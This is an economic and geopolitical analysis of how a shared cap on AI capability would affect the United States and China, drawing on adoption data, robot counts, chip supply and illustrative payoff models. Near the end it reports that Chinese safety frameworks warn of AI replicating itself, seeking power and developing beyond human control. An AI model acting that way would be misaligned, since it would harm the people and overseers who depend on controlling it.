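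Theft could also close the gap much faster than the model allows, because a stolen copy of the best American AI system would let China catch up at once. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from secure against a determined government, so if the United States races ahead, China may get the resulting systems almost immediately. It concludes that slowing down while improving security could leave America with a larger lead than racing would.

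Supporters of an American slowdown often claim that it would slow China too. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that this is why he now favours American regulation first, followed by an invitation to China to match it. His colleagues say Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. It seems right that China would slow somewhat, since some spillover clearly exists, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Gan's model isn't an independent check on it, because the 12-month catch-up time came from Kokotajlo's own group.

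An American halt would also take time to slow Chinese developers. They would still have six months of American progress to absorb when it began, and they would slow down most when they had nearly caught up.

If China depends heavily on American progress, a temporary American halt would be safer, but the United States would lose more from a common ceiling. A follower that gets most of its progress from the leader can't overtake while the leader keeps moving, so without a ceiling the American lead could last as long as American developers kept up their pace. A ceiling would remove a lead that China couldn't close by itself. *America First* points out that some people argue both that China will overtake the United States and that its models are copies of American ones, but copying alone would never put China ahead.

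## What China could still gain from capped AI

Under a common ceiling, American and Chinese developers would eventually offer models of the same quality. One argument that this would favour China is that once capability stops rising, nobody can charge extra for a better model, so competition makes the best permitted models cheap. The advantage then passes to the country that uses these models most widely and can build the machines they control. On this view, China should benefit more because it has more factories, robots and electricity than the United States.

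A freeze would break this chain early, because American models would stay better. Even under a common ceiling, China's skill at using AI wouldn't by itself mean that it gains from the ceiling, since it can fill its factories with AI without one. Suppose AI would eventually add 60 to the Chinese economy and 100 to the American one without a ceiling, but 40 and 45 with one (invented figures). China would lose 20 even if its factories used the capped AI well, while the United States would lose 55, and the American lead in gains from AI would fall from 40 to 5. So a country that is better at using AI than at advancing it can hope to lose less than its rival from a ceiling, but that doesn't mean it would gain.

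### Cheap models

Chinese developers already give away many capable open-weight models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research firm Rhodium Group, counts more than 2 billion downloads of Chinese models in 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. These made up 41 per cent of the site's downloads, compared with 31 per cent for American models. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often fetch the same model repeatedly, but they show that developers outside China take these models seriously.

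American companies are among the users of Chinese models. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, nearly halved its AI spending while its engineers used more AI, partly by sending their requests to cheap Chinese models by default. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Chan's (2026) testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

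These cases support the claim that models become cheap once a free one is good enough. They don't show that low prices favour China, because the companies saving money here are American. Chinese developers earn little directly from models they give away, and Goujon and colleagues report that some now require larger commercial users to negotiate a separate licence.

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has argued that having the best model may matter less in consumer products than in business, where a more intelligent model makes workers more productive. Under a common ceiling, Chinese developers could compete for the business customers who now pay for the best American models.

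### Beijing's plans for adoption

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued the "AI Plus" initiative, a plan to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan sets a target for new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

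The State Council's examples of smart devices include AI-powered phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables, so consumers could help meet these targets by replacing their phones, even if no factory changed how it works. The targets therefore look easier to meet than if they measured the share of the economy with AI built deeply into it, which is how people often read them. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* reads them this way. Goujon and colleagues call the targets vague and difficult to quantify.

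In January 2026, several Chinese ministries issued a plan for AI in manufacturing, which CSET has translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. By 2027 they want three to five general-purpose industrial models in use, along with 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects. They also want to select 1,000 companies as examples for others. These targets are small for the world's largest manufacturing economy. They amount to a programme of trials, which would not transform Chinese industry in two years.

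The plans still matter, because local officials compete to carry them out. As American Affairs explains, officials win promotion by delivering visible results in the sectors Beijing favours. Many cities give AI companies vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of renting compute to train models, and Hangzhou has offered vouchers worth up to $1.1 million each. Hangzhou also pays developers 1 million yuan for making a model open-source and 5 million yuan for a product that manufacturers or heavy industry can use.

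Hao Chen of Harvard Kennedy School and Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School call the Chinese strategy "diffusion-forward", where diffusion means adoption. In their April 2026 working paper, summarised in the HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, they contrast an American view of AI as a tool for mental work with a Chinese view of it as an input to production, like steel or electricity. Beijing sets goals, local governments turn them into mandates, and more than 2,000 state-backed funds invest in companies that serve those goals.

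In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen added that adoption on this scale also needs large manufacturers willing to try the products and a home market big enough to sustain them. Having the best models doesn't automatically give a country either of these. He cited Tesla, which has some of the most advanced self-driving software but needed years of work in factories and with suppliers before it could mass-produce competitive cars. If Chen and Rithmire are right, a ceiling would stop progress where the United States is strongest and leave China's system of support intact.

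Their main case study is UBTECH, a Shenzhen robot maker. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the company to bring its robots into the local car industry. UBTECH's plant there reportedly made its first Walker S2 humanoid robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. This is good evidence that a Chinese city can help a company produce robots quickly, but it isn't evidence of how much useful work the robots do.

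Chen himself is cautious about that. He told the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia that humanoid robots have not yet spread, largely because of limits in the models that control them. Language models learn from text, while a robot on a busy production line has to judge distances, predict how objects will move and avoid hazards in real time. This complicates the claim that a ceiling suits China, because China's best opportunity may depend on models that nobody has built yet. A ceiling would not necessarily rule them out, since a model can control a robot arm well without being good at hacking or AI research. But a treaty that banned broad areas of research might still block them.

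### What an existing model adds to a factory

Existing models can do some factory work, such as spotting faulty products. In an invented example, an electronics plant makes a million circuit boards a year, 3 per cent of them faulty. Its inspectors catch 80 per cent of the faulty boards. The other 6,000 reach customers, and each costs $150 to replace.

The plant installs cameras and an existing vision model that catches 95 per cent. Only 1,500 faulty boards now get through, so the plant saves

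4,500 × $150 = $675,000 a year.

If the cameras and computing cost $100,000 a year, the net gain is $575,000. A future model that caught 99 per cent of faulty boards would miss only 300 and save another $180,000. A ceiling that ruled out that model would cost the plant the extra $180,000, but the plant would keep the $575,000. Other plants that had not yet bought an inspection system could still make the same gain after the ceiling came into force.

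This argument holds for inspection because a better model can add nothing once a plant catches every fault. It fails for a robot that can't yet fit a cable into a car door, because if the ceiling is below the capability that job requires, the factory gets none of the benefit.

An American plant would save just as much with the same inspection model. China's advantage is that it has more plants. It accounts for a little under 30 per cent of world manufacturing by value, compared with roughly 17 per cent for the United States, according to World Bank figures.

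But present models are best at text and code, which are more useful in offices than on production lines. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of the Chinese economy and a tenth of the American one. Services make up a little over half of the Chinese economy and about four fifths of the American one. Suppose capped AI raises output by m per cent in manufacturing and s per cent in services. Ignoring other sectors, the gains are roughly

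China: 0.25m + 0.55s

United States: 0.10m + 0.80s

China gains more than the United States, as a share of its economy, only if the gain from AI in manufacturing is at least two thirds larger than the gain in services. Present models probably help banks, shops and hospitals more than factories. Better robots could change that, so China's relative position might be worse under a ceiling at today's level than under one that allowed such robots.

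### Robots, parts and electricity

The evidence on robots is much firmer than the evidence on AI in factories, because the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, counts robots every year. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). American factories installed almost 38,500. In China, the electronics industry installed the most, at 96,400, and carmakers increased their installations by 38 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese companies supplied 55 per cent of the robots installed in China.

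American factories nevertheless have more robots per worker. IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) gives 323 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in the United States and 193 in China. Earlier reports had put China far ahead. Yicai Global's *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline*, for instance, put China at 470. The IFR's new figure for China uses employment data from the country's economic census, which presumably includes many more factory workers. Singapore has 873, so the new figure also contradicts Goujon and colleagues, who write that China is about to overtake Singapore as the world leader per head.

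But China is catching up with the United States. The previous figures were 307 for the United States and 166 for China, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), so the American figure grew by 5 per cent and the Chinese one by 16 per cent. At those rates, the two countries would be level in about five years.

Many industrial robots repeat the same programmed movements all day without using AI. In *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*, the IFR expects the wide adoption of AI in traditional industrial robots to take another five to ten years. A country's robot count therefore measures how many machines AI might one day control, and China's high count is weak evidence of how much it uses AI today.

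China is also strong in robot parts. Goujon and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies make up 63 per cent of the humanoid robot supply chain. They also cite a Morgan Stanley estimate that replacing all the Chinese parts in one version of Tesla's Optimus robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. American developers have better software for now. Chan calls American robot-control models the best of their kind but doubts that American companies can increase production as quickly as Chinese ones. A common ceiling might let China catch up in robot software while the United States still depended on Chinese parts.

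Winning the market for robots would not necessarily make China much richer. Chen thinks that if engineers solve the technical problems, robots could follow the path of solar panels and electric cars, with rapid growth, falling prices, too many factories and a surge in exports that provokes other countries. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that total profits in China's electric vehicle industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. Foreign customers would get part of the benefit through low prices, unless their governments blocked the imports. Goujon and colleagues think China's success depends on access to foreign markets, and warn that without it China could end up with factories it can't use.

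Electricity is a clearer Chinese strength. China generates more than twice as much as the United States, and Chan says it added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. About 80 per cent of that was solar and wind, which produce well below their full capacity on average. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres running American hardware, more than double what they project for the United States. Chinese chips use about 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing, so with them that electricity would support only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of American hardware. That would still be enough to match the United States, if China had the chips.

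### Whether China adopts AI faster

CSIS compares three surveys of AI use in the United States and China and finds that they contradict each other. One is by the software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes, another by the consultancy McKinsey, and the third by Microsoft.

| Survey | Who uses AI | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
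| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents who regularly use AI for work | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in whom the researchers counted and what they counted as use. SAS and Coleman Parkes polled 1,600 decision-makers worldwide, who are likely to know more about AI projects than the average employee. The poll showed China well ahead in use, but American organisations were slightly more likely to have fully implemented AI. China's lead in use may only reflect more companies running trials.

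McKinsey's figures cover Greater China and North America rather than China and the United States alone. Almost the same share of respondents used AI for work in both regions. In Greater China, 25 per cent used it only for work and 31 per cent used it both for work and outside it. In North America, the shares were 15 per cent and 42 per cent.

Microsoft estimates that Americans are much more likely than Chinese people to use AI, but that China has more users in total, with about 150 million people of working age compared with 58 million in the United States. Microsoft bases these estimates on data from its own software, which it adjusts for differences in devices and internet access, so it could easily miss people who only use AI through Chinese phone apps.

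Microsoft's estimate for China appears to have been too low or soon out of date. In June 2026 ByteDance's chatbot app Doubao alone had 324 million monthly users, according to the rankings that Goujon and colleagues use. That is more than twice Microsoft's total for all AI products seven months earlier. It is also equal to about a third of China's working-age population, though some users are children, pensioners or people outside China.

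In the same rankings, ChatGPT's app has almost 995 million monthly users, but they are spread around the world, so the figure doesn't measure how many Americans use AI. Across the 20 most popular AI apps, American products had about 1.4 billion users and Chinese ones 1.3 billion, counting people once for each app they use. These figures don't measure how much extra output people get from AI, because a person who asks a chatbot for recipes counts as much as an engineer who uses one to redesign a production line.

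Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a technology with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity, raises productivity only after it has spread through many industries, which takes decades. The country that spreads it most widely pulls ahead, even if another country leads in inventing it. One of his examples is the United States in the late nineteenth century, when Germany had better scientists in several fields but American industry adopted new machine tools widely and American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan led several electronics industries in the 1980s but did not overtake the American economy, which Ding attributes to the slower spread of computing through the rest of Japanese industry.

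If Ding is right, a lead of a few months at the frontier was never likely to decide which country became more powerful, and the United States would give up less under a ceiling than many of its officials fear. But his theory favours China only if China is good at adoption, and in a 2023 article, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, he found that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. AI Plus, a national campaign that began after the article, may have improved adoption, but the surveys don't clearly show that it has.

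### What holds China back

A ceiling would not end China's shortage of advanced chips. Goujon and colleagues call the shortage a serious challenge to Beijing's plans for adopting AI, because agents that work through long, complicated tasks need large data centres. A phone or a factory computer can handle simpler jobs. Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, have some capacity to make 7-nanometre chips. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has more than 11 times that capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nanometres.

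China's chip shortage would probably become less serious under a ceiling. Suppose that each year engineers halved the computing needed to run a model at the ceiling, which would be slow compared with the recent fall in prices. After three years, a country with an eighth as many chips as the leader could serve as many users as the leader did at the start. The leader would also become more efficient, but extra capacity is worth less to a country that already has enough. A long-lasting ceiling would also give Chinese chipmakers time to expand. Chan cites a report that they aim to increase production of advanced chips fivefold in one to two years, though export controls on manufacturing equipment make that difficult.

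China's weakness in business software would be harder to fix. In 2024, 37 American companies each sold more than $1 billion of online business software, nearly $240 billion in total. No Chinese company reached $1 billion, according to Goujon and colleagues. An American company may therefore get AI as a new feature in software it already uses, while a Chinese company is more likely to have to build or commission an AI tool. CSIS adds that relatively few Chinese companies use cloud services, which makes it harder to deploy and update AI on a large scale. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together have more than half of the world's cloud market.

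Goujon and colleagues suggest that China could turn this weakness to its advantage. AI has made software much cheaper to write, so Chinese companies could have AI build their own tools instead of subscribing to products as American companies do. China also has no large domestic software industry to protect. The idea is plausible, and a ceiling at or above today's level would not prevent it, because current models already write software well. But someone still has to maintain the tools, and a company with a good accounting package has little reason to replace it.

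China's plan might also cause trouble at home. Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* lists several ways the plan could fail, including too little venture capital and wasteful competition among cities, but Singer worries more about what happens if it succeeds. AI could take jobs from graduates faster than the government can respond, and young people who worked hard to enter good universities might find their field transformed by the time they leave. In AI Plus, the State Council called for employment risk assessments, so officials have at least noticed the danger.

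Local officials have less reason to worry about it. Chen told the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia that the cities leading in AI rely heavily on migrant workers, who usually lack local household registration. Officials there have no formal political responsibility for them. He doesn't expect China's shrinking workforce to solve the problem, because AI is more likely to disrupt office work than to replace carpenters or electricians. A government afraid of unrest might welcome a ceiling because it would limit how many jobs AI could do. But a ceiling near today's level would still let AI automate a lot of office work.

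### The two countries, layer by layer

Goujon and colleagues compare China with the United States and its partners in eight layers of technology, from minerals to apps. They turn market shares into scores from 0 to 4.

| Layer | United States | Partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
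| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Communications networks | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Apps and digital services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

China outscores the United States in five of the eight layers. If the scores of American partners, who include Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union, are added to the American ones, China leads in only three: raw materials, energy and devices. The two sides tie on models, and the American side leads in the other four. The partners matter most in semiconductors, where they contribute more than three quarters of the American side's score. American strength after a ceiling would therefore depend partly on their continued cooperation.

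China's score for models presumably comes largely from the popularity of its open-weight models, and doesn't mean they have caught up with American ones. The eight layers also don't matter equally. A country can't make up for missing chips with extra minerals, except by threatening to withhold minerals from countries that make chips.

A ceiling would directly affect only AI models. The United States would keep its cloud services and business software, which help it bring AI into offices, and China would keep its minerals, devices and electricity, which should help it bring AI into machines. Since current models are better at office work than at controlling machines, the United States might get more immediate value than China from using AI under a ceiling at today's level.

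### What people have measured

China leads the United States in robot installations, electricity generation and model downloads. The United States has more robots per worker. Researchers have also counted AI users in both countries, but the results depend too much on the method to show which country is ahead.

The most important part of the argument is that Chinese factories will get more out of AI than American businesses do, and this is inferred from official targets, subsidies and a few companies such as UBTECH. The State Council's 70 per cent target reflects what Beijing wants, and a new phone may count towards it as much as a new production line. To test the inference, researchers would have to ask similar companies in both countries how much their output or costs changed after they adopted AI. None of the three surveys that CSIS compares did that.

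## What China would give up

China would lose little from a ceiling if it only wanted to use existing AI. But at least two of its leading developers say they are trying to build systems far stronger than today's, and both have begun using AI to do it.

### What Chinese developers are building

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in a four-hour question session in May 2026 that he puts artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of profit, according to a transcript that leaked in July. AGI means AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reported that DeepSeek had not confirmed the transcript. The state-owned outlet Yicai still covered it, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

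In the translation in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang also says that each model should first help DeepSeek build the next one, which he calls the fastest route to AGI. This is recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up further improvements to AI. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to slow the same process. Liang admits that nobody has yet solved what he considers the main problem, getting models to keep learning after training. He seems untroubled by what might follow if someone did. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

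Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had already gone further in public. In September 2025 he told a conference in Hangzhou that AGI now appeared inevitable and would be only a beginning. He expects AI to learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself until it surpasses them, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) says the speech was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Its author had previously found a "faith gap" in China, where people in the industry talked constantly about AGI without believing in it.

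Wu may not have closed that gap. Alibaba rents out computing power, so he has a reason to predict high demand for it. But by September 2026 the company had announced that its Qwen3.8-Max model had spent a month improving itself in fully automated runs (Alibaba, 2026). The model went through 33 cycles of designing, testing and correcting its own training, and its score on one widely used index rose from 40 to 45. These are the company's own figures, and they describe further training of an existing model, which is much easier than designing a successor. Alibaba also plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, two to four times as many as its current flagship, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026).

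### Whether Beijing wants superintelligence

It is less clear that the government shares these aims. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. He says they want a general-purpose technology that will improve the rest of the economy. The podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass, 2026) describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". The AI Plus plan fits this reading. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, as saying that the plan doesn't cite AGI as the driver of change and focuses relatively little on frontier development.

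The other reading is that Beijing wants superintelligence and is keeping quiet about it, perhaps because announcing the aim would give Washington an argument for tighter export controls. The evidence is indirect. Fortune (2026) reported that a state investment fund that leads Beijing's work on AI has bought a stake in DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that the government has begun to treat frontier developers as national assets to nurture and protect, according to HK01's *梁文鋒揚言不希望DeepSeek成下一間騰訊式企業 冀能實現AGI*.

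The state's investment in DeepSeek and the absence of superintelligence from the AI Plus plan are both weak evidence of China's aims. The state fund put in 1 billion yuan of the more than 50 billion that DeepSeek raised, according to Sinocism (2026), while Liang put in 20 billion himself. A government set on superintelligence would presumably have bought more than 2 per cent of the round. Bloomberg's comparison was with steel mills and shipyards, which Beijing built up for their exports. AI Plus is a plan for adoption, so it has no need to discuss superintelligence, and a government hiding such an aim would leave it out.

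I think the first reading is better supported, but it only describes what Beijing wants now. Chinese companies could get close to superintelligence without the government asking for it, and officials could then decide they want it. A ceiling would remove that option, which has some value to Beijing even if it never uses it.

### What a ceiling would take away

Under any ceiling that held, China would lose its chance to overtake the United States at the frontier. That chance may be better than the gap in compute suggests. Liang told investors that research on continual learning uses very few chips and mostly needs ideas, and he compared it to a lucky dip that anyone can reach into. If he is right, someone in Hangzhou could make the next big discovery before anyone in San Francisco. A ceiling that also banned such research would remove one of the few ways a country with much less compute could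 take the lead.

Finding the idea would not be enough, though, because American companies could apply a published discovery on far more chips. Liang described computing power as DeepSeek's biggest constraint. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Tencent's Yao Shunyu also says that Chinese businesses are less willing to pay for AI and that China has too few people prepared to bet on entirely new approaches.

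Investors have nevertheless paid for a share of this chance. They valued DeepSeek at about $54 billion before adding their own money, while Liang spoke of earning a few hundred million dollars from business customers this year. If those sales reach $500 million, the valuation is more than 100 times sales, compared with about 25 times for OpenAI at a trillion dollars. DeepSeek's value may therefore depend even more on future progress than OpenAI's does, although the sum at risk is far smaller. Liang told investors that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek would devote itself entirely to selling access to its existing models. He thought this could support a listed company, though he did not claim that the company would be worth $54 billion.

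A freeze would also keep China in second place for as long as the agreement lasted, which might matter to Beijing because of hacking. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A freeze that month would have left those models in American hands and stopped China from training models to match them. But it would also have spared Chinese defenders, as much as American ones, from attacks that kept getting stronger.

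Chinese developers could still compete on price while in second place. HK01 reports that one standard task costs 2 cents with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $2.75 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, although V4 Flash is a cheaper class of model.

China might also earn less from its chip industry. Chan compares the country's effort to make that industry self-sufficient to the Manhattan Project, and says Chinese chips made up nearly 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90 per cent. Some of the demand for Chinese chips comes from loyalty to the self-sufficiency effort. According to ChinaTalk, Liang said DeepSeek buys from Huawei mainly to support a domestic hardware industry.

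A ceiling would reduce the need for the enormous chip clusters that train ever-stronger models. Alibaba says its newest chip, due in early 2027, can be linked in clusters of up to 500,000. If the agreement also made American chips easier to buy, some Chinese customers would probably go back to them. But China is so short of chips for running models that its manufacturers should be able to sell what they make for some years. The money already spent is gone either way, so only future returns count as a loss. Beijing would still want its own chips in case the agreement collapsed.

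The military loss is the hardest to judge. Chan says that Chinese military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both defence and attack. They could continue with drones, image recognition and anything else that existing models can do, but they, like the Pentagon, could not develop much stronger systems. This could hurt China more if its generals hope that new technology will make up for American advantages in older weapons. The Straits Times reported that a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations urged governments in September to approach military AI cautiously and avoid an arms race, but such a statement is weak evidence of China's military plans.

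Any ceiling worth signing would need inspectors, and China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies. It relies on state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Foreign inspectors would want to count chips. ChinaTalk quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", which presumably means chips covered by American export controls. An inspector who found them would give Washington evidence against the company. Inspectors might also learn how many good chips Chinese factories really produce.

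Many of China's best models are open-weight, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' parameters secret. American companies could therefore lose more than China from inspections of models, though China could lose more from inspections of hardware.

A country that is good at using AI loses more when better AI never arrives. Suppose a future model would raise output by 10 per cent wherever companies used it, and would spread through 60 per cent of one economy and 40 per cent of another. If a ceiling ruled that model out, the first economy would miss out on a 6 per cent gain in output and the second on a 4 per cent gain. So if China really is better at adoption, it would lose more from any capability the ceiling rules out than it would if it were worse at adoption.

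Wu thinks most of the value is still to come. He compared AI coding to the light bulb, an early use of electricity that came before the most important products. According to ChinaTalk, Liang expects self-improving AI to go on to solve robot control, so a ban on self-improvement could also hold back China's robot makers.

### What a ceiling would spare China

Above all, a ceiling would protect China from an American breakthrough that it could not match. Chinese developers have already felt some of this pressure. The Information (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos "spooked" DeepSeek into raising $7.4 billion, after three years of relying entirely on Liang's wealth.

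The chance to overtake and the danger of an American breakthrough belong to the same gamble. Suppose the first country to reach superintelligence gains 100, the other loses 100, and a ceiling leaves both at zero (invented figures). If China has one chance in five of being first, the race is worth

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −60.

In this example, China would gain 60 from the ceiling and the United States would lose 60. China should prefer to race only if it thinks its chances of winning are better than even. If it would lose 200 by coming second, it would need better than two chances in three. Rapid copying would reduce both the gain from winning and the loss from coming second. The example leaves out the possibility that superintelligence harms everyone.

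A ceiling would also save China the expense of competing, though it would save the United States more. Chan says Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Chinese officials also recognise the danger of losing control of AI. Their first safety framework, in 2024, said AI might one day replicate itself and seek power, and the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The third version came out on 14 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). An official standards body wrote it under the guidance of China's internet regulator. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement in its preface as a trend that has already appeared.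 It says the possibility of AI developing beyond human control "demands attention and vigilance", as translated in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

This is good evidence that people close to the Chinese government take seriously the risk that a ceiling is meant to prevent. The document also calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks, which could give negotiators somewhere to start. But being vigilant about a risk is far from accepting a limit, and the document makes promoting AI innovation the first priority. Eight days after it came out, Alibaba was advertising its progress in recursive self-improvement, and its shares rose by 5 per cent.

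How much Beijing would give up to avoid losing control of AI depends on whether it thinks a ceiling is necessary. CNA reports that Chinese policymakers generally believe they can contain AI's risks through standards, regulation and state oversight. A government that believes this would see less reason to accept a ceiling, even if it feared the same disaster as the people proposing one.

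## How the height of the ceiling changes who loses more

One formula can combine most of what each country stands to gain or lose:

value = survival chance × (frontier income + absorbed share × use value available)

Use value available is what an economy would gain from AI if every firm, factory and public service made full use of it. The absorbed share is the fraction of that gain a country actually gets, which depends on adoption. Survival chance is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe that ruins both countries. The formula leaves out military position, as did the earlier comparison of absolute and relative losses.

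The following invented figures show how the inputs interact. They are not estimates of real losses.

| | No ceiling | Ceiling near today's level | Ceiling at top-expert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use value available | 100 | 30 | 80 |
| American frontier income | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Chinese frontier income | 10 | 5 | 5 |

American frontier income starts much higher because American developers earn much more today. Both ceilings apply to both countries, so Chinese models eventually match American ones and neither country can charge much extra for quality. The absorbed share is 0.4 for the United States and 0.6 for China, which assumes that China is better at adoption. Surveys of AI use don't clearly show this.

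Leaving out risk for now, the United States gets 40 + 0.4 × 100 = 80 without a ceiling, and China gets 10 + 0.6 × 100 = 70. The same sum for each ceiling gives these results:

| | US value | China's value | US loss | China's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 80 | 70 | | |
| Near today's level | 17 | 23 | 63 | 47 |
| Top-expert level | 37 | 53 | 43 | 17 |

The United States loses more under either ceiling. Raising the ceiling from today's level to top-expert level reduces China's loss by 30 and the American loss by only 20, so the gap between their losses grows from 16 to 26. An American official who cared only about the margin over China would therefore prefer the lower ceiling, although it leaves the United States much poorer.

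### What adoption changes

Now suppose that the United States is the better adopter, with a share of 0.6, and China has 0.4.

| | US value | China's value | US loss | China's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 100 | 50 | | |
| Near today's level | 23 | 17 | 77 | 33 |
| Top-expert level | 53 | 37 | 47 | 13 |

The United States still loses more but stays ahead of China, by 53 to 37 under the top-expert ceiling. With the original shares, China would be ahead by the same margin. Once frontier income is equal, which country is ahead depends only on adoption.

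Adoption has much less influence on which country loses more. The gap between the two losses is

US loss − China's loss = extra frontier income the US loses + (US share − China's share) × use value ruled out.

The United States loses 35 of frontier income and China loses 5, so the first term is 30 in every case. With the original shares and the top-expert ceiling, the second term is −0.2 × 20 = −4. It is negative because China, the better adopter, loses 12 of the use value that the ceiling rules out, while the United States loses 8.

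A country's absorbed share could also change with the height of the ceiling. Today's models are more useful in offices than on production lines, which suits the American economy. Stronger models might control robots well enough to suit China's. Suppose the United States absorbs 0.6 and China 0.4 under a ceiling near today's level, but 0.4 and 0.6 with stronger AI. The United States then loses 57 and China 53 under the low ceiling, while their losses under the top-expert ceiling are still 43 and 17. On these assumptions, China has much more reason than the United States to ask for a higher ceiling.

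### Adding the risk of catastrophe

Suppose that the top-expert ceiling leaves a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the risk without it is either 20 or 40 per cent. With the original shares, the formula gives:

| Risk without a ceiling | US value without → with | US change | China's value without → with | China's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 → 35 | −29 | 56 → 50 | −6 |
| 40% | 48 → 35 | −13 | 42 → 50 | +8 |

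China gains from the ceiling if the risk without one is above about 28 per cent. The United States gains only if that risk is above about 56 per cent. If the risk is between those figures, only China should want the ceiling.

The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If Washington put the risk without a ceiling at 40 per cent and Beijing put it at 10 per cent, each would expect to lose about 13. The United States has more to lose but is also more worried, so an observer might wrongly conclude from the equal losses that the ceiling treats the two countries equally.

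The formula also understates how bad a catastrophe would be. It values a catastrophe at zero, the same as a world in which AI adds nothing to the economy, but human extinction would be far worse than that. If a catastrophe counts as −200, both countries gain from the ceiling even when the risk without it is only 20 per cent, the United States by about 1 and China by about 24. A government's decision may therefore depend as much on how bad it considers a catastrophe as on how likely it thinks one is.

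### MIRI's draft: a halt near today's level

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt progress near present capability. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit. But the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year, so a developer could probably now match R1 within the limit. New models trained within the limit would fall well short of the strongest systems of 2026, although people could keep using the ones that already exist.

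Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would have drawbacks besides the loss of the American lead. It would give up beneficial AI capabilities, impose losses on industry and financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. Only the United States would lose the lead, and it would bear most of the market losses, which is consistent with the higher American loss in the worked example.

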